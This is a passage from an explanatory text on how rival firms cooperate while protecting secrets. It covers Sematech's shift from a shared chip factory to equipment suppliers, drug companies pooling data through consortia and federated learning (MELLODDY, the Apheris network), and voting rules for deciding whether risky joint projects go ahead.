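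The partners repaired part of the damage by agreeing to develop a larger engine together, and they later extended CFM to 2040. GE still makes the core. An INSEAD teaching case attributes the venture's durability to careful design, including the partners' distinct roles and how they managed the interface. Sales of more than 42,500 engines probably also helped, since neither partner would lightly give up half of that revenue.

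### Do firms rely on these protections, and do they work?

Oxley and Sampson tested whether rivals limit what they do together. They examined 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved at least one electronics or telecommunications equipment maker. The table groups the alliances by what the partners did jointly. In the last column, "no leading firm" means none of the partners appeared on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies.

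| Joint activities | Alliances | Partners in the same industry | Partners from the same country | No leading firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 131 | 15% | 66% | 53% |
| Research and manufacturing | 19 | 26% | 37% | 74% |
| Research and marketing | 37 | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| All three | 21 | 14% | 67% | 81% |

By these figures, 71% of the alliances between firms in the same industry covered only research, compared with 62% of the others. The difference is small and was statistically weak in the full analysis. The clearest sign of caution is that none of the 37 alliances combining only research and marketing joined firms from the same industry, although about five would have if industry made no difference.

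Nationality had a stronger effect. Partners from the same country limited their joint work to research in 71% of cases, compared with 52% for partners from different countries. Oxley and Sampson attribute this to competition in the home market. But firms often choose a foreign partner for its sales network, which would produce the same pattern even if firms did not fear leaks. Firms that lagged behind the leaders were more willing to combine activities, perhaps because they had less to lose.

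Shared ownership seemed to protect some activities better than others. Alliances that included manufacturing were more likely to be equity joint ventures, where partners could monitor each other more closely. Firms appeared to handle the risks of joint marketing by avoiding it. Contrary to Oxley and Sampson's expectation, partners in the same industry were less likely to form an equity venture in several versions of the analysis.

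*Choosing Between Safeguards* argues instead that direct competitors tend to choose shared ownership so that they can monitor what they exchange, while firms narrow an alliance's scope when it has several partners or crosses borders. Data from various industries supported the claim about several partners, which suggests that a large consortium needs a narrower task than a venture between two firms.

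Both studies record which protections firms choose but not how many secrets leaked, so they are better evidence of what firms fear than of which protections work. They also leave out rivals that were too worried to form an alliance.

### How long secrecy is worth paying for

The National Academies found that aircraft know-how spreads quickly through product sales, patents, licences and publications, so no firm can expect to keep a technical lead indefinitely. An airliner or engine typically takes three and a half to four and a half years from the decision to build it to the first delivery. Secrets that would spread within three years may therefore be public before the joint product reaches a customer.

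Suppose a secret is worth 10 a year to its owner for at most three years. Protecting it perfectly is then worth at most 30. If that protection delays a joint product that would earn each parent 40 a year, and a full year of sales is lost, the owner loses 40 to save at most 30. Its partner also loses 40 and gains nothing.

The trade-off is different for knowledge that stays secret longer, such as a manufacturing process that nobody can work out by taking the product apart. Parents can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by setting each restriction to end when the secret is likely to expire. They can also agree in advance to open the relevant files to a joint team after an accident, when the cause may lie partly on each side of the interface.

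## Sematech and the choice of work that rivals can share

Locked rooms and restricted files slow joint work. Firms can avoid some of this delay by choosing work that exposes fewer secrets. The members of Sematech took about two years to find such work. They began with the manufacturing process, which every chip maker guards, and later spent most of their money on the machines that all of them bought.

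### How the members ran it

Sematech's 14 members included IBM, which made chips mainly for its own products, and firms such as Intel and Micron, which sold chips to others. All of them feared Japan's chip makers. The world market share of American firms that sold chips to others fell from 57% to 43% between 1981 and 1986, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report to Congress for the federal council that reviewed the consortium. A Japanese research consortium of the late 1970s partly inspired Sematech.

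The members together paid about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department paid about the same. Flamm and Wang describe the original dues as 1% of a member's chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the members' total, or $15 million. Each member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid. SEMI/Sematech, an association of American equipment and materials suppliers, also had a seat.

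The members set the research agenda in stages. In 1987 and 1988, scientists and engineers from industry, government and universities met in workshops to identify the most promising technologies. A planning group turned their conclusions into "roadmaps", which listed the advances each area of production would need, and the board approved them. Managers then wrote a yearly operating plan with staff, budgets and deadlines.

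The plan also needed the approval of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1988, DARPA complained that the plan was too vague about timetables, responsibilities and costs. The Defense Department also wanted more work on factories that could switch between small batches of specialised chips. It released its share of that year's operating budget only in May, after Sematech had agreed. After that, DARPA interfered little. It paid in large annual grants, which gave it few chances to manage the details.

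Sematech's charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws barred it from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced their products. Managers encrypted data and gave proprietary information only to people who needed it. A poster at the headquarters in Austin, Texas, warned staff that "Loose Lips Sink Chips".

Engineers on loan did much of the work. Sematech planned to have 650 full-time staff by the end of 1989, including 400 on two-year assignments from the members, who would learn the new methods and take them back to their companies. But an ambitious engineer had reason to refuse two years away from the people who decided promotions. Sematech's officers told Mayer that they had no trouble recruiting people who were "among the best" at their companies. In October 1991, however, the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* reported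 that members would not commit their best engineers.

### The first plan: a shared factory

Sematech first proposed to do more than 80% of its research in-house, according to *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. It built an experimental factory in Austin, where it planned to copy two memory-chip production lines, one from IBM and one from AT&T. Engineers would then improve the process until they could make circuits 0.35 microns wide (a micron is a millionth of a metre) by 1993, six to twelve months before the leading foreign firms. The members would copy the results in their own factories.

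IBM and AT&T kept ownership of the technology they lent, and the other members would share only in what Sematech itself developed. Neither company lent its most advanced work. IBM's line made four-million-bit memory chips, while its laboratories were already testing chips with four times that capacity. IBM was more generous with some materials, and Sematech planned to use IBM's own light-sensitive coating for the next generation of chips.

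The factory disappointed the members for several reasons. Chip makers improve a process mainly by running it at high volume and correcting the faults that appear. The Austin factory could process hundreds of silicon wafers a day, compared with thousands at IBM's plant, and Sematech could not sell its output to pay for higher volume. The large members were also spending far more on their own processes than Sematech was spending on its own. Gordon Moore of Intel told the National Research Council's symposium that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology from the consortium, while others expected joint research on manufacturing.

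### The move to equipment suppliers

While the factory struggled, the members' American suppliers were losing their market. In 1979, the nine largest makers of chip-making equipment were all American. By 1989, four of the top five were Japanese. One of the most important machines is the stepper, which projects circuit patterns onto a wafer. The American company GCA sold 175 of the 240 steppers bought worldwide in 1981, while Nikon of Japan sold 15. In 1985, Nikon sold 145 and GCA 115.

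American chip makers worried that they would depend on suppliers with close ties to their Japanese competitors. They reported waiting an extra two years or more for advanced machines from several Japanese firms. The Los Angeles Times judged the evidence for such claims sketchy, but the fear still united the members. None of them could afford to rescue the American suppliers alone.

Sematech therefore shifted spending from its factory to outside research, which took 20% of the budget in 1988, 30% in 1989 and a planned 53% in 1990, according to Mayer (1990), in *SEMATECH 1990*. By 1991, equipment programmes alone took more than 60%. Managers had hoped to reach 40% in 1989, but disputes with suppliers over intellectual property delayed them, and they had signed only three contracts by the end of June.

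That month, Sematech created an Investment Council of senior executives to approve every project. Projects that would prevent dangerous dependence on foreign suppliers came first, followed by projects that would give members earlier access to important technology, and then risky projects with high potential returns that a single firm might not attempt. By June 1990, Sematech had signed 22 contracts to develop new equipment, materials and methods and 13 to improve existing equipment. It aimed to pay 30% of the cost of a development project and 10% for an improvement project, with the supplier paying the rest.

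In the largest of these projects, Sematech bought 14 steppers from GCA and placed them in four members' factories. The members ran the steppers on their own production lines and reported how the machines performed, so that GCA could correct the faults. GCA gained sales and a detailed test of its machine under several sets of working conditions. Each member could help without showing the others the rest of its production line.

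### Why machines are easier to share than processes

The market model used earlier for cost-cutting findings shows why the members preferred this work. Suppose two chip makers sell at a price of 100 minus their total output. The large firm has a better process and makes each chip for 50, while the small firm's cost is 60. They could share the large firm's process, which would cut the small firm's cost to 50, or they could help a supplier build a machine that saves each firm 5 per chip.

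| | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint work | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Large firm shares its process | 278 | 278 | 556 |
| Both use a better machine | 469 | 136 | 605 |

The large firm loses 122 by sharing its process and gains 69 from the better machine. The small firm gains from both, but far more from the process. Mayer observed a similar split in 1989. The largest members already had advanced processes and wanted Sematech to keep their American suppliers in business, while smaller members wanted "major infusions" of process technology. The large members had that technology, so the small members could not get it without their cooperation.

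Working on machines also reveals less. A member that reports a stepper drifting out of alignment after 200 hours tells its rivals little about its own methods, and they may have the same problem. Most of a chip maker's advantage comes from how it combines and adjusts its machines in a sequence of more than 100 steps, which it can keep to itself.

Equipment work still carries some risk. American chip makers had traditionally given suppliers a list of requirements instead of developing machines with them, partly to protect their circuit designs. In a GAO survey of 31 suppliers, 21 complained that chip makers did not share data on how the equipment performed. In June 1990, Sematech's members agreed on guidelines for giving key suppliers this data and more information about members' plans. Suppliers could also sell the improved machines to foreign chip makers, although Sematech and its members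 had the right to buy first.

The failure of a separate venture, U.S. Memories, shows how much harder it is for rivals to make the product itself together. Four American chip makers and three computer companies proposed it in 1989 to manufacture memory chips under licence from IBM. It needed $500 million from shareholders and another $500 million in loans. Texas Instruments, Motorola and Micron, which were already making such chips or returning to the market, stayed out, and the venture closed in January 1990. Falling chip prices also deterred investors, so rivalry was not the only cause.

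### Objections and departures

Some suppliers and chip makers objected to the new programme. Robert Graham, who ran the equipment maker Novellus, told the Los Angeles Times that Sematech acted as a kingmaker by choosing one company for each technology, usually the largest. GAO's survey gives this complaint some support. Eleven of the 13 suppliers with Sematech contracts rated their benefits as good or excellent, compared with 7 of the 18 without contracts.

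T. J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, a chip maker outside the consortium, criticized contracts like the one Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, had for joint work with Intel. He called them "kick-back contracts" because they returned money to a firm that paid dues. Sematech replied that only 4% to 5% of the $160 million it had awarded in equipment contracts, or at most $8 million, went to members. Critics also said that members would have paid for much of the work anyway, and the size of the payments does not settle that question.

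The members' agreement let them leave after two years' notice, which they could first give in December 1989, six months after the reorganisation. Harris, LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992. Flamm and Wang mention a variety of reasons without listing them. The timing fits the change of programme as a cause, but the chip market had also weakened. Growth in worldwide sales slowed from 38% in 1988 to 11% in 1989, and forecasters expected almost none in 1990. A firm short of money had reason to question its dues regardless of how Sematech spent them.

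The other 11 members stayed, and in 1992 they adopted a new long-term plan. It aimed to shorten the time between generations of technology, simulate processes on computers before building them, and make machines from different suppliers work together.

### The end of federal money and the arrival of foreign members

Federal support for Sematech was supposed to last five years, but Congress extended it. The support totaled about $850 million and ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. The members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the best evidence that many of them found Sematech worth its cost. It is strong evidence about the firms that stayed, since they could have left, but it does not show that the subsidy was necessary later on or that taxpayers received a fair return.

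The subsidy probably mattered at the start. The lawyer Clark McFadden told the National Research Council's symposium that Sematech would have been unlikely to form without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they could not risk being left out.

Sematech originally admitted only American firms, and in 1988 it turned away NEC of Japan, although NEC had a factory in the United States. This rule became harder to defend when Sematech turned to work on machines that suppliers wanted to sell worldwide. In 1995, the members decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for the industry's move to 300-millimetre wafers. They set up a separate body, International Sematech, in 1998 and merged the original consortium into it the following year. The merged body had 13 members, eight of them American.

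Moore was disappointed that almost no new American firms had joined, even though the number of American chip companies had grown rapidly. The choice of work may help explain this. A firm outside a consortium cannot use the consortium's secret process, but it can usually buy a machine the consortium helped improve. It pays no dues and may only have to wait a little longer. Outsiders can therefore also benefit from work that members can safely share, which weakens their reason to join. Sematech later moved to Albany, New York, where a state university institute absorbed it in 2015.

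### What researchers measured

Flamm and Wang found only three reasonably rigorous studies of Sematech's effects. Link, Teece and Finan (1996) estimated members' rate of return on their investment by asking them to value the benefits of a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The companies had never tracked these benefits systematically, so their answers were partly guesses. Where a company would not guess, the researchers counted the benefit as zero, which probably made the estimated return too low. The study did not try to measure benefits to non-members or to the public.

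Irwin and Klenow (1996) asked whether joining Sematech changed how much firms spent on their own research. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 firms, six of which joined Sematech, from 1971 to 1993. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes in each year, each firm's age and its spending the year before.

In estimates that give larger firms more weight, Sematech membership reduced research spending by about 1.5% of sales. A member with sales of $1 billion would spend about $15 million less a year. The reduction grows to about 2.4% of sales in the long run, because each year's budget depends partly on the previous year's.

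Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mainly stopped duplicating one another's research, and that this gave the government no reason to subsidise them. They expected that members' spending would have risen by up to 1% of sales if Sematech had instead persuaded firms to pay for research that mostly benefited others.

Flamm and Wang reassessed this study and found serious errors. The published table swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. With each firm weighted equally, research fell by 0.01% of sales, not the published 1.04%, so the average member had barely cut its research. The sample also included 12 firms that did not make chips.

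Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data. Their estimates of how membership affected research spending ranged from a rise of 1.2% of sales to a fall of more than 6%, depending on the method and the firms included. The methods that best corrected for the influence of the previous year's spending mostly gave results too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Flamm and Wang conclude that members may have reduced their research somewhat, while Flamm told the symposium that the difference was roughly zero.

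Members that split the cost of the same preliminary work spend less and learn just as much, so even a clear fall in spending would not show that Sematech had failed. Members could also spend more in total if the savings made further projects worthwhile. Flamm and Wang reject Irwin and Klenow's conclusion about the subsidy because a change in spending does not show what kind of research Sematech did or whether it deserved public money.

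In his 1996 doctoral thesis, John Horrigan studied how share prices responded to Sematech's technical announcements. Prices rose at members that made both chips and computers or other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved at members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. One possible reason is that competition forced chip sellers to pass on their savings, while the system makers kept theirs. Some non-members' shares also seemed to gain, which fits the idea that improved machines helped the whole industry.

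### How much of the recovery was due to Sematech

American chip and equipment makers both regained market share in the 1990s. At the symposium, Moore said that many factors had contributed, Sematech among them, and noted that Intel alone was paying more tax each quarter than the government had ever invested in the consortium. But Intel's taxes are poor evidence of the consortium's value, because Intel had left the memory market in the mid-1980s to concentrate on microprocessors, a decision that did not depend on Sematech.

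The chip makers' recovery also began too early for Sematech to have started it. Texas Instruments, Motorola and Micron were all expanding in memory chips in 1989, and Motorola and Micron did so with technology licensed from Toshiba and IBM. Sematech did not plan its first major transfer of manufacturing technology until early 1990. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan had already set a minimum price for memory chips, and Mayer believes this kept American firms from leaving that market entirely. Sematech was also small, with a budget of $200 million a year. Its chief executive, William Spencer, put other spending on the same technologies at $4 billion to $5 billion.

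The case for Sematech is stronger in equipment, where most of its money went after 1989. The suppliers' market share began to recover at about the time its programme took effect. But according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), projects with two of the main suppliers were behind schedule, and it was unclear whether those companies would sell enough machines to compete. Flamm and Wang's estimates for suppliers that worked with Sematech were generally positive, but too uncertain to show that these suppliers did more research than others.

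Industry opinion is a weak guide to Sematech's value, because some executives who privately doubted it would not criticise one of the few forms of government help they had. The evidence supports giving Sematech some credit for the suppliers' recovery and a smaller, unmeasured amount for the chip makers' recovery.

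## How drug companies pool data and safety tests

Sematech's members could cooperate on machines because they all bought from the same suppliers. Drug companies have less common ground, because their most valuable input is data from their own experiments. Each company patents the molecules it discovers, and a rival that hears of a promising one too early may patent it or a close relative first. But the companies have good reasons to share. About 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), and companies rarely publish the animal studies that could have helped competitors avoid some of those failures.

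### Publishing results for everyone

In the early 1990s, biotechnology companies began to identify fragments of human genes in bulk and apply for patents on them. By early 1994, Human Genome Sciences had filed for 9,900 sequences, and Incyte claimed to have filed for another 40,000. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how drug companies feared they would have to license many of these patents before they could sell a product. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one collection. Merck instead paid university laboratories to publish sequences so that nobody could own them.

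The next contest was over SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. In July 1997, Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset to build two private SNP databases and patent useful SNPs. Thirteen drug and information technology companies joined public and charitable funders in the SNP Consortium, which started work in 1999 and put its findings in the public domain.

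The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. It had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually released 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. The work cost more than $50 million, most of it from companies. Even if the 13 companies had split the full cost equally, each would have paid about $4 million, far less than Abbott had planned to spend.

Outsiders got the same data for free, but this did the members little harm because their aim was only to stop anyone from owning the SNPs. By 2005, even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well release their own data.

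Alan Williamson, the Merck executive behind the company's publishing project, described research tools in general as "pre-competitive" for drug companies, but those tools were the products Incyte and Genset sold. Sturdy concludes that the drug companies were defending their position against smaller firms rather than serving the public. The timing supports this, since the drug companies acted each time a biotechnology company threatened to control the data, although the public also gained.

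The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), formed in 2003, also publishes all its results without patenting them. It works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and makes chemical probes, small molecules that block a protein so that researchers can see what it does. The consortium worked with nine drug companies and had produced 1,195 structures and 17 probes and related tools by 2013, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. In 2008 it supplied 20.5% of the new kinds of structure in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, as Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009) report in *SGC*.

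Members influence the work by nominating the proteins they want studied. A company's nominations would show rivals where it is looking for drugs, so the SGC keeps them confidential. When it publishes a structure, competitors learn the protein's shape but not which member nominated it. The member gets the structure it asked for, but no exclusive right to it.

Open release also avoids most of the bargaining over terms, because nobody has to agree on who owns the results. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* reports that the SGC has given out thousands of samples of its chemical inhibitors with hardly any transaction costs.

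The approach is now spreading to data for training AI models. Pfizer and the SGC lead Ligand-AI, in which companies, universities and hospitals measure how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and make the results public, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). The British-led project OpenBind hopes to eventually publish half a million structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Its August 2026 release contained 717 new structures, according to *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026).

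### Proving safety tests to regulators

Before a company tests a drug in people, it has to look for organ damage in animals. The usual sign of kidney damage is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but the level can stay normal after a drug has begun to injure the kidney. Several companies had developed markers that could reveal the damage earlier.

A safety marker that a company keeps to itself is of little use, because it cannot replace the standard test until regulators trust it. A company that uses its own test to clear its own drug has an interest in the drug passing, and it has evidence only from the drugs it has tried. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, run by the non-profit Critical Path Institute with advice from American and European regulators, dealt with both problems. Its members shared their methods and tested one another's, so a marker had to work in rivals'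 laboratories too. They could do this without revealing the molecules they hoped to sell.

In May 2008, American and European regulators accepted seven kidney markers for use in laboratory research, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Japan's regulator also accepted them. Some of these markers show which part of the kidney is injured. *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children* notes that one of the seven, KIM-1, is specific to the part damaged by aminoglycosides, a common group of antibiotics.

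Acceptance for human trials took much longer. In 2018, the American regulator approved a set of six markers for first trials in healthy volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 procedures for approving markers at Europe's regulator between 2008 and 2020, of which just nine ended in formal qualification. Only three of the nine came from a company that wanted a marker for one drug programme, and all three concerned the same Alzheimer's drug.

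Regulators give rivals a reason to cooperate, but when they approve a marker, firms that did none of the work also benefit. Suppose the evidence for a marker costs 30 to collect and an accepted marker saves each company 10. No company would pay for it alone. If five companies split the cost, each pays 6 and gains 4, while a sixth that stays out gains the full 10. The consortium works only if enough companies expect it to fail without them. Members get some advantages over outsiders, since they help choose which markers go forward and learn to use them earlier.

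### A neutral holder for old safety studies

Pooling test results is harder than pooling methods, because each result is about a particular molecule. Even a molecule that failed may be secret, since its owner may be working on a similar one. The European project eTOX ran from January 2010 to the end of 2016 and cost €18.7 million. It gave the data to Lhasa Limited, a neutral British non-profit that already handled confidential data for several companies.

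Each company decided how secret each of its records was. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, describe the categories:

- public data, open to anyone
- non-confidential shared data, open to all participants in the project
- confidential shared data, open only to the owner and Lhasa, unless a model builder signed a secrecy agreement with the owner
- in-house data, which the owner kept but could use to check the project's models.

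A company could also share a study but hide the molecule's structure. Other members could then see, for example, that a compound had damaged rats' livers at a certain dose. But without the structure, they could neither tell which chemical features to avoid nor train a computer model to recognise them.

By April 2014, 13 companies had contributed data from 3,970 reports to the shared eTOX database, which covered 1,214 drugs and drug candidates. Several companies were using it to compare new candidates with old ones. Progress was slow because most of the reports existed only on paper or as scans, and staff had to copy out the data by hand after their lawyers had cleared it. Some companies required approval for every report, even when they had already shared the molecule, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. Companies also used different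 words for the same finding, and after four years the project had matched only 67% of the terms for tissue damage to a common list.

Most of the studies lasted four weeks or less. Of those shorter than 20 days, 66% either did not fully follow the official standard for laboratory practice or had no information on compliance. Companies may have shared the data they valued least, but short studies are also the most common kind in their archives, and data on failed compounds is valuable to members that might otherwise repeat the failure.

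A successor project, eTRANSAFE, has shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. But *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, an October 2026 review, finds that companies are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, including failed compounds.

Third parties can also share conclusions instead of records. AstraZeneca and Roche used an outside company, MedChemica, to compare pairs of molecules that differ by one small change, according to *BIGCHEM*. The comparison can show that a change makes a drug last longer in the body, and chemists can apply that lesson to their own molecules.

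### Training a model on data that stays at home

In federated learning, several organisations train one computer model while each keeps its own data. Ten drug companies tried this in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests. Together they had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022).

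The model was a neural network, a program whose predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers (weights). It had two parts. All ten companies shared the trunk, which turned a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company had its own private head, which turned that description into predictions for the company's own tests. The training worked like this:

1. Each company used the same software to convert its molecules into lists of structural features. It removed the original structures and the names of its tests before loading the data.
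2. Each company ran a small batch of its data through its copy of the model and calculated how every weight should change to reduce the errors.
3. It applied the changes to its private head directly and told nobody about them.
4. It disguised its changes to the trunk with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up the ten sets of changes and returned the total. Every company then removed the remaining disguise and updated its trunk.
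6. The companies repeated this with further batches until the predictions stopped improving.

The table shows how the disguise works for one weight and three companies. Each pair of companies agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. All three also add a number that the server does not know.

| Company | Real change | Numbers agreed in pairs | Number hidden from the server | Sent to the server |
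|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | +100 | 174 |
| B | −1 | −50, +70 | +100 | 119 |
| C | 3 | −20, −70 | +100 | 13 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 300 | 306 |

The server receives only the last column. The companies subtract 300 from that column's total and get 6, the combined change, without seeing one another's contributions.

The partners shared control of the project and jointly approved the rules for preparing data. An outside firm audited the platform before all ten drug companies approved it, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code. The final year's computing cost about $1.2 million, a small sum for ten large drug companies.

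All ten companies got better predictions than from their own data alone, but the typical gain was small. Oldenhof and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. By this measure, predictions of whether a molecule was active improved by 4%, and estimates of its level of activity improved by 2%. A 4% improvement would raise a score of 0.70 out of 1 to 0.712.

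The gains were markedly larger for safety and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, probably because these matter for almost every drug, while tests of whether a drug works differ more between companies. The shared models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecule, with estimates of the increase ranging from 5.5% to 12%. In the blog post *Paper comment* (2023), a chemist who joined early discussions of the project points out that even 5.5% of a one-million-molecule library is 55,000 more molecules. Most of those predictions are that a molecule will not work, so they are useful mainly for deciding what not to make.

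### What could still leak

A company's changes to the trunk depend on its data, so anyone who sees them can test whether the company trained on a particular molecule. Such tests were right more than 90% of the time when they used a single company's changes. A rival could use them to learn what the company was working on, so MELLODDY disguised the changes.

The total leaks less, since a member can still learn from it that somebody in the group used a certain molecule, but not who. This protection is weaker in smaller groups. In the table, A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 6 and learn that B and C contributed 2 between them. If B were the only other member, A would know B's change exactly.

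Privacy also depends on a stable membership. If signs of a molecule disappear from the total when one company leaves, the molecule was probably that company's. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. Adding random noise to the results would give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it made the predictions too inaccurate. The companies accepted the remaining risk after the audit. The analysis assumed that members might try to learn each other's data but would follow the procedure.

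Worry about leaks also affected the data the partners contributed. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that they treated even the similarity between their molecules as a secret, so they could not compare their collections to find overlaps.

### The protein-structure network

A newer project uses federated learning to predict how a drug molecule fits into a protein. The public Protein Data Bank holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more in their own files. Apheris (2025), a Berlin software company, announced in March 2025 that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would use their structures to improve OpenFold3, an open model from Columbia University. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October.

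The project started from a model that already worked and adjusted it using more than 20,000 private structures. Unlike in MELLODDY, all the members wanted to predict the same thing, so they could train a single model. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, and the server waited for updates from all five companies before combining them. In *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, Apheris calculates that if one company takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round, 100 rounds take 40 minutes longer. A company could therefore join a run only when its computers and approvals were ready.

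Apheris tested the federated model on 1,056 private structures that the companies had left out of the training. The model placed the drug accurately 10 percentage points more often than the best public model, and got the details of the drug's contact with the protein right 11 points more often, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. The federated model also beat every model trained on one member's data alone.

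The comparison with public models favours the federated model, because the test structures came from the same companies as its training data. The federated model's gain over the single-company models is better evidence that sharing helped. Its gain over the public models is not directly comparable with MELLODDY's 4%, which measured the gain over each company's own model. Apheris sells the software for this kind of work, so it has an interest in a good result.

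The network now has nine members. Each decides project by project whether to take part and sets the rules for what may run on its own data. Apheris is the neutral party and handles the planning and contracts. In a second project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target.

### Who contributes and who gains

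MELLODDY showed that pooling can be unfair even when no one cheats. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that companies contributing a lot of data gained little, and less than those contributing only a small amount. Diminishing returns explain this. Suppose a model trained on n units of data scores n/(n + 10). A company with 40 units gets 0.80 alone, and one with 10 units gets 0.50. If they pool their data, both get 0.83, so the large company gains 0.03 and the small one 0.33.

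One remedy would be to pay each company for its contribution. The standard way to calculate a fair share is the Shapley value, which averages the improvement a company brings to each possible group of the others. With ten companies, this would mean training a model for each of 1,023 possible groups. The disguise that protects each company's secrets also hides its contribution, which makes it harder to reward companies that share more.

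Screening partners is easier when one company runs the platform. Eli Lilly lets smaller companies use its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab and, in return, trains the models on their data. Lilly received more than 600 applications and had accepted about 50 by April 2026, after interviews about the quality of each applicant's science. This arrangement limits free-riding but puts one competitor in charge of the models, which a large rival would be less likely to accept.

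Poor data is harder to catch when nobody can inspect it. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no reason to corrupt its data, because doing so would usually damage its own predictions most. That is a good reason not to expect sabotage, but a company could still leave out its best data, receive the common trunk, and then train further on what it kept. The protein-structure companies agreed on common quality thresholds, though each had to check its own data.

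Companies have usually taken longer to agree on terms than to do the science. The SNP Consortium needed more than a year of talks. The blog post on MELLODDY praises the result but calls the project's start painful. Apheris says its five companies produced their model in under ten weeks, but that count excludes the contracts, security reviews and data preparation that came before the first training run.

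Companies have also changed which work they treat as precompetitive. For twenty years, drug companies have paid the SGC to publish protein structures. Structures with drugs attached can now train valuable models, so companies treat the ones they hold as an asset. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the network's work on OpenFold3 would improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris says the finished model belongs to the companies that took part. Only four of the nine members have so far joined the project to predict how tightly a molecule binds, which is closer still to choosing a drug.

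Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it. Existing files mainly cover molecules that companies have already found interesting, but a model also needs examples of what does not work. Companies do not have to clear new data report by report because it was never secret. But they have to pay for it, and competitors that contribute nothing can use it.

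## Who decides whether risky work goes ahead

The parents of a joint venture often have to decide together whether risky work goes ahead, because one accident can cost all of them money. If they disagree about how dangerous a project is, the outcome depends on the voting rule. By contrast, drug companies can pool their safety tests and still decide separately which molecules to try in people.

### What each voting rule gets wrong

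Suppose five parent companies each judge whether a project is safe, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can start the project, a dangerous project is stopped only when all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a dangerous project goes ahead 67% of the time. Under majority voting, it goes ahead only if at least three companies are wrong, and under unanimity only if all five are.

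| Votes needed to go ahead | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project does not |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring more yes votes makes the parents less likely to approve a dangerous project but more likely to reject a safe one, so the best number depends on how harmful each mistake is. A parent is four times as likely to vote yes on a safe project (80%) as on a dangerous one (20%). The reverse holds for a no vote, so each no cancels a yes, and each remaining yes multiplies the odds of safety by four. If safe and dangerous projects are equally common, the odds that a project is safe are 4 to 1 after a vote of 3 to 2, 64 to 1 after a vote of 4 to 1, and 1,024 to 1 after a unanimous vote of 5 to 0.

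The parents should therefore accept a bare majority, three of five votes, only if an accident would cost less than four times what a safe project would earn. They should require four votes if it would cost between 4 and 64 times as much, and all five if it would cost between 64 and 1,024 times as much. Above 1,024 times, the project should not go ahead even with five yes votes. Launching an airliner like the A380 mainly risks the owners' money, so the ratio is low. An oil well or a reactor can harm many people who own no part of it, so the parents should require more votes.

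Parent companies that agree on the odds may still differ in how much risk they will accept. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models how organisations combine their members' attitudes to risk, and finds that requiring unanimity makes a group more cautious than letting any one member approve a project.

### The unilateralist's curse

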